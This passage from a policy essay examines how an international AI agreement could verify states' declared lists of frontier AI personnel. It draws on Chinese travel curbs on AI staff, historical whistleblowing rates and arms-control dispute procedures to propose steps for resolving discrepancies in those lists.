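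Housing and travel limits are most noticeable when a project isolates its staff. In the 1930s, staff at one Soviet laboratory for dangerous diseases lived in monks' cells at a former monastery and could not leave the grounds without special permission, according to Zilinskas. An AI project could leave fewer such signs, because its engineers could live at home and connect to a distant data centre.

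People without expertise can also be useful witnesses. During the Second World War, German intelligence officers questioned Soviet prisoners who had worked at military facilities, and collected the names or locations of seven institutes around Moscow and Leningrad that were supposedly involved in germ warfare. Zilinskas says some of the officers' information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. Electricians and guards could provide similar information about a hidden data centre.

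It would also be harder to hide the nature of the work from an AI engineer than from a machine operator at Oak Ridge, because someone who trains a very large model can tell how large it is. She might still believe that her government had declared the model, but she could check if she were allowed to look up her own entry in private.

### China's limits on travel by AI staff

Travel limits are a weak sign by themselves, as recent reports from China show. In early 2025, Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by the Taipei Times (2025). Executives who did travel had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek employees who worked on its models had to hand in their passports, but it could not establish whether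 the company or the state had imposed the rule (*Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*).

By May 2026, top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). Nusca (2026) writes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that China had long restricted travel by academics and executives of state-owned companies, but that focusing on AI and including private companies were new. It was unclear whether seniority or role decided who needed approval.

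The travel limits widened again in September. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026), citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. This is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that separate rules, which took effect on 15 September, allow exit bans for people who break technology export rules. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in the article, warned that the authorities could define the grounds vaguely and change them easily.

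These accounts suggest several motives for the curbs. Nusca sees them as a way to protect trade secrets. The Wall Street Journal's sources said officials feared the United States might have executives detained and use them as bargaining chips, as happened to a Huawei executive in Canada. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* interprets the policy as an attempt to stop skilled people from leaving for good. Officials became more worried about losing people after Meta bought the Chinese-founded company Manus for $2 billion, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), citing Bloomberg. China ordered Meta to undo the purchase and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country.

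A foreign inspector might also suspect that China imposed the travel limits because it was gathering staff for a secret project, though none of these reports says so. The limits apply to prominent people at well-known companies, and a government without a secret project would still have the other reasons to impose them. A travel limit on someone China had declared as a lecturer at a provincial university would be much more suspicious.

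Whatever the motive, travel limits make a secret project harder to expose. Pasechnik defected during a trip to Paris. An engineer who can't leave the country, or can leave only without her children, is less likely to defect, and a promise of asylum is worth less to her. But the rules are easier to impose than to enforce as the number of people affected grows towards several thousand, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

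The policy could also help a verification body, because officials need some record of who requires approval to travel. If China joined an agreement, inspectors could ask to compare that record with China's declaration. They would have reason to ask about anyone who needed permission to travel because of frontier AI work but was missing from the declaration. China could hide such omissions by editing the record first.

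### Would anyone notice a secret project?

Baker and colleagues propose personnel-based checks, which rest on the optimistic argument that frontier AI takes many people and chips, and that somebody would notice them. But they say that the success of whistleblower programmes depends on the "number and loyalty of accomplices".

Past cases suggest that insiders' loyalty and opportunity to talk can matter more than how many of them there are. Suppose Biopreparat averaged 16,000 staff, half its later size, over the 17 years before Pasechnik defected. If he was the first insider to tell the West, that is one informant in about 270,000 years of work. At Los Alamos, at least three people passed secrets to the Soviet Union within about two years. If the laboratory averaged 3,000 staff, that is one informant for every 2,000 years of work, a rate more than a hundred times higher.

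| Secret project | Chance of an informant each year at Biopreparat's rate | At Los Alamos's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 500 people | 0.2% | 22% |
| 30 people | 0.01% | 1.5% |

Both cases are unusual and the staff averages are guesses, so the percentages are only illustrations. But cutting the staff from 500 to 30 lowers the chance by a factor of about 15, while using Biopreparat's rate instead of Los Alamos's lowers it by a factor of more than 100. Biopreparat's staff lived in a closed country and had good reason to fear punishment. Los Alamos employed several people who sympathised with the Soviet Union, and Soviet intelligence officers were ready to receive what they brought.

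An agreement could try to move a secret project closer to the Los Alamos rate by offering whistleblowers safe channels, asylum and money. Scher models the payments on an American programme for reporting financial misconduct, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He largely agrees with Baker and colleagues on the value of whistleblowers.

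Scher is more worried about secret data centres, which he calls the most difficult challenge because a violator could use them both to test ideas and to run AI models that do research. Once AI can do most of the research, even a complete list of experts might not reveal such a project.

The need for experts may already constrain a secret project less than optimists assume. DeepSeek built models that rivalled the best American ones with about 200 named contributors, and it hired mostly recent graduates. A state could probably find that many capable people without using anyone listed in its baseline declaration. However, DeepSeek worked openly, could recruit widely and published its methods, all of which a hidden team would find harder.

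The dispute therefore depends mainly on whether a state can hide a large data centre and whether the project needs people whose departure from other laboratories would be noticed. Inspectors have two separate chances to find a project that needs both a large data centre and experienced recruits, but a personnel declaration offers almost no protection against one that needs neither. Scher is right to put computing first, because the need for experienced people is likely to fall sooner than the need for chips. The list would still be useful against a state that started late and had to recruit from known laboratories, especially in the first months, when several people from the same team might leave without any notice of their arrival elsewhere.

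## Handling a mismatch between the list and other records

Most mismatches will have innocent explanations, such as a misspelt name or a late change notice, since even accurate screening of one source produces several false flags for each true one. A verification body needs a procedure that resolves mistakes privately and with little effort, but that a state with something to hide can't prolong for years.

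Existing arms-control rules provide most of the procedures needed to handle a mismatch. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a state that doubts another's compliance ask for an explanation and, if necessary, demand an inspection. The Additional Protocol, which widens the IAEA's rights in a country, lets inspectors visit a location to settle a question about the "correctness and completeness" of a declaration, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Under START I, a joint commission handled disputes, following rules in the *Protocol on the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission*.

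Suppose that in May 2029 a developer in State A publishes a report on a new model and credits an engineer, Elena Duarte, with work on pre-training, but State A's declaration doesn't list her. The verification body could take the following steps, with days counted from when an analyst notices the mismatch.

| Step | Deadline | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log the mismatch | Day 0 | New START inspection reports |
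| Rule out a matching error | Day 10 | None |
| Ask the state to explain | Answer by day 20 | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX(2) and (4): 10 days |
| Request documents, then a meeting with her | Documents by day 27, meeting by day 41 | START I commission protocol, section III(4): 7 days for further information |
| Widen the check | Day 70 | Additional Protocol, Article 4: usually 24 hours' notice of a visit |
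| Refer it to the political body | Day 70 | Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX(7): 60 days after the request |

### Before asking the state

The log should contain copies of both records as they stood that day, because web pages change and states amend their declarations. It should also have room for the state's answer. In New START inspection reports, inspectors could write down an ambiguity, the host country could add a clarification, and each side kept a signed original.

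Two analysts should then look separately for ordinary causes. Duarte might be on the list under a married name. She might have started three weeks ago, in which case her change notice isn't due yet. Or she might live in another country, in which case that country should have listed her.

The verification body doesn't have to pursue every remaining mismatch. Article 4.a of the Additional Protocol bars the IAEA from checking declarations "mechanistically or systematically", as the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540* notes. The body could send wrong start dates to the state in a quarterly batch, but it should open a separate inquiry when a pre-training engineer is missing from the list.

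### Asking for an explanation

Under the chemical weapons rules, a state asked to clarify a doubt about its compliance must answer within 10 days and explain how its information resolves the doubt. The requirement to explain is worth copying, because without it a state could send hundreds of pages of payroll records and leave inspectors to work out whether the records account for the mismatch.

MIRI's model treaty cuts the deadline to five days, and If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* notes that even this might be too long, given how quickly digital developments can spread. A five-day limit makes sense for a suspicious training run but not for a missing name. When the U.S. government receives a chemical weapons question, it gives the company concerned five working days to supply information. That is normally a calendar week, so under a similar rule a developer's answer could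 arrive after MIRI's deadline. Ten days is a better limit, provided the state has to preserve the relevant records as soon as it receives the question, because a developer can delete an account in seconds.

The question should also stay private. If a state sends its question through the chemical weapons treaty's Executive Council, the council must tell all the other members. Open Nuclear Network (2024) concludes from past cases that formal requests for clarification create "a very public stage", and that confidence is easier to build in private. START I's commission kept its work confidential, and its commissioners could settle questions between sessions. An AI agreement should do the same, particularly because the questions will name individuals. The verification body should ask the questions itself, so that a government that supplied a name does not have to raise the matter.

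Another IAEA rule worth adopting, Article 4.d of the Additional Protocol, bars the agency from drawing conclusions from an inconsistency until the state has had a chance to clear it up.

### Documents, meetings and visits

If State A replies that Duarte left in March, before the declaration's date, inspectors can ask to meet her and to see her contract, her last payslip and the record of her accounts being closed. The agreement has to give them these rights explicitly. The US Code's *Procedures for complementary access* excludes personnel data from the IAEA's visits to American sites unless the Additional Protocol requires it. If Congress wrote the same exclusion into the law implementing an AI agreement, a developer could refuse to show Duarte's contract.

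When someone credited in a report is missing from the list, inspectors can widen the check to the other people credited with her. Suppose 12 of the 60 people credited are missing from the list. If all 12 came through one staffing agency, the agency's records are probably wrong. If all 12 worked on the same unannounced project, inspectors should visit.

The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of such visits, or two hours if its inspectors are already on the site, according to the US Department of Energy (2021). In a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons treaty, the state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border. Engineers can leave a building much faster than that, so inspectors would do better to look for accounts, desks and chips than for people. Inspectors also need an address, and knowing that a name is missing from the list often doesn't give them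 one.

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither of the two states involved can vote. If the accuser abused the right, the council can consider making it pay some of the cost. Governments have avoided the procedure altogether. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have used it in April 2018, instead of launching airstrikes a week after the chemical attack in Douma. Since governments didn't use the procedure even then, they are unlikely to use a similar one over an engineer missing from a list, so the IAEA's smaller and more routine visits are a better model.

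### When the state won't answer

If the question is still open 60 days after the verification body asked it, the matter should go to the governments. At this stage under START I, a state had seven days to answer a request for an urgent session and could delay the session by at most 10 days from the proposed date. The parties could also agree on a special visit to the site instead.

However, a deadline doesn't guarantee that a state will attend a meeting. New START required its commission to meet within 45 days of the requested date. In November 2022, Russia postponed a meeting in Cairo the day before it was due to start, then refused to reschedule it (Bugos, 2023, *Russia Suspends New START*). The State Department (2025) reported that Russia had failed to convene any sessions since 2022. Talks on a replacement for the expired treaty had not begun in late September 2026, according to *Kremlin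 Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026).

If a state does not answer a query about a mismatch, an AI agreement should impose a consequence that takes effect without a meeting. For example, the licence of the project concerned could be suspended until the state answers.

This matters most under the draft by Scher and colleagues, whose Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. If the two had a dispute and the council followed the chemical weapons rule, neither could vote. An inspection would go ahead because nobody could vote to stop it, but the council could not impose sanctions. If both could vote, the accused country would hold one of the two votes.

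The verification body should report separately on whether the state failed to declare someone and whether it ran a forbidden project. Russia stopped sending data updates, yet the US government judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the limit on deployed warheads in 2023, according to Lawfare. Iraq's list was badly incomplete, although the country had no active weapons programme.

### How much one mismatch should count

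Suppose inspectors initially estimate a 5% chance that a state is hiding a project. They then find a mismatch that a hidden project would be three times as likely to produce as honest error would.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 such states are hiding a project. If the mismatch appears in 30% of those 50 and in 10% of the 950 honest states, it appears in 15 states that are hiding a project and 95 that are not. A state with the mismatch therefore has about a 14% chance (15 in 110) of hiding a project. If a second, independent mismatch occurs at the same rates, an average of 4.5 states hiding a project and 9.5 honest states would have both, which raises the chance to about 32%.

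Odds make the calculation quicker. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19, and each mismatch triples the first number, so the odds are 3 to 19 after one mismatch and 9 to 19 after two.

The result depends heavily on the initial probability. Inspectors who started at 1% would reach only 8% after both mismatches, while those who started at 10% would reach 50%. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence and disagree in good faith about whether to be alarmed.

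The state's answer can matter more than the mismatch. Suppose 90% of honest states could produce a genuine record of Duarte's departure, and 40% of cheating states could forge a convincing one. The chance that State A is cheating would fall from 14% to about 7% if it produced the record, and rise to nearly 50% if it couldn't.

This assumes that the mismatches are independent, but errors with a common cause are not. Suppose a single bug in State A's software drops every name that contains an accent, and ten engineers disappear from the list. An inspector who tripled the odds for each missing engineer would be more than 99.9% sure of a secret project.

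How much a second mismatch matters depends on how likely it is, given the first. An honest state whose software has already dropped one name might have a 60% chance of dropping another, instead of 10%. If a cheating state has a 70% chance of a second mismatch, that mismatch raises the chance of concealment only from 14% to about 16%.

Omissions that share a cause can also be deliberate. If ten engineers are missing from the list and all they have in common is that they worked on pre-training at one site, a software bug is a poor explanation.

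### Letting states correct their mistakes

A state that expects punishment for every error has a reason not to correct old ones. The correction periods suggested earlier, six months for the baseline and 60 days for later changes, would remove that reason. They would also let states submit their first declaration sooner. The Additional Protocol allows 180 days for this, but a state that could correct its list later could submit a rough version after perhaps 60 days, and inspectors could start work on it.

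States can catch some errors before they submit anything. According to the NRC, facilities must send their forms to the Commerce Department by 31 January for the American update due at the IAEA by 15 May. A three-and-a-half-month gap would be far too long for personnel, but developers could send their change notices by day 20 of the 30 allowed.

After the correction period, penalties should depend on what the people responsible knew:

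- If a state reports its own error late, inspectors check more of that developer's entries.
- If inspectors find a careless error first, the developer pays a fine.
- If an official or manager knowingly certifies a false entry, that person faces prosecution and the developer loses its licence for a time.
- If the government ordered the omission, the political body treats it as a breach by the state.

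A grace period could reward delay. A state could leave 30 engineers off the baseline, have them work in secret for almost six months, and then correct the list without penalty, gaining nearly 15 person-years of undeclared work. Protection ends once inspectors ask about someone, so waiting carries some risk, but not much if the team is well hidden.

The objection justifies an exception. People who can copy model weights or change training code should have no grace period, because the access register can list them automatically and there is no honest reason for a gap of several months. The protection should also cover only the faulty paperwork, so if a correction reveals forbidden training, the state should still answer for the training. With these limits, the protection has a modest drawback and some benefit, since it gives a government that regrets a secret project a way to admit to it.

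### Protecting a researcher who isn't listed

Someone who works on frontier AI may not know that their name is missing from the list. Their employer or government decides what to submit, and they can check their entry only if someone has told them they should have one. The agreement should presume that an omission isn't the worker's fault and bar the employer from dismissing them over it. Workers should face a penalty only if they knowingly gave false information.

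Asking a state about a researcher missing from its list could put her in danger. If the state hid her on purpose, it will learn from the question that inspectors know who she is, and it may suspect her of talking to them. When the name comes from a published report, the verification body should say so. When it comes from a whistleblower or an intelligence agency, the body could ask about everyone on her team, or mix her name with those of 30 people whose entries are in order.

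If inspectors can safely reach the person whose records don't match the list, they should speak to her before they write to the government. She might say that she left the field years ago, which would resolve the mismatch. She might also ask for help leaving the country. If she refuses to meet them, they shouldn't count it against her, because she may be afraid or busy.

These rules can't fully protect someone from her own government. If pursuing a mismatch could endanger her, the verification body may have to leave it unresolved for months and look for another way to investigate the same project.

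### Five common mismatches

| Mismatch | Likely innocent cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A model report credits an engineer who isn't on the list | She left before the baseline, or the list uses another spelling | Check dates and other names, then ask the state |
| A departure notice has no matching arrival | She joined a bank or stopped working | Ask her to confirm her new employer, and see whether teammates left at the same time |
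| A company declares 150 people but insures 260 | The other 110 work in sales, catering or administration | Ask for a breakdown by role |
| An account that can change training code has no register entry | An administrator set it up for testing | Have the developer preserve the logs, and ask who used it |
| A man declared as a university lecturer visits a data centre every week | He does a few hours of consulting | Ask for his contract, then meet him |
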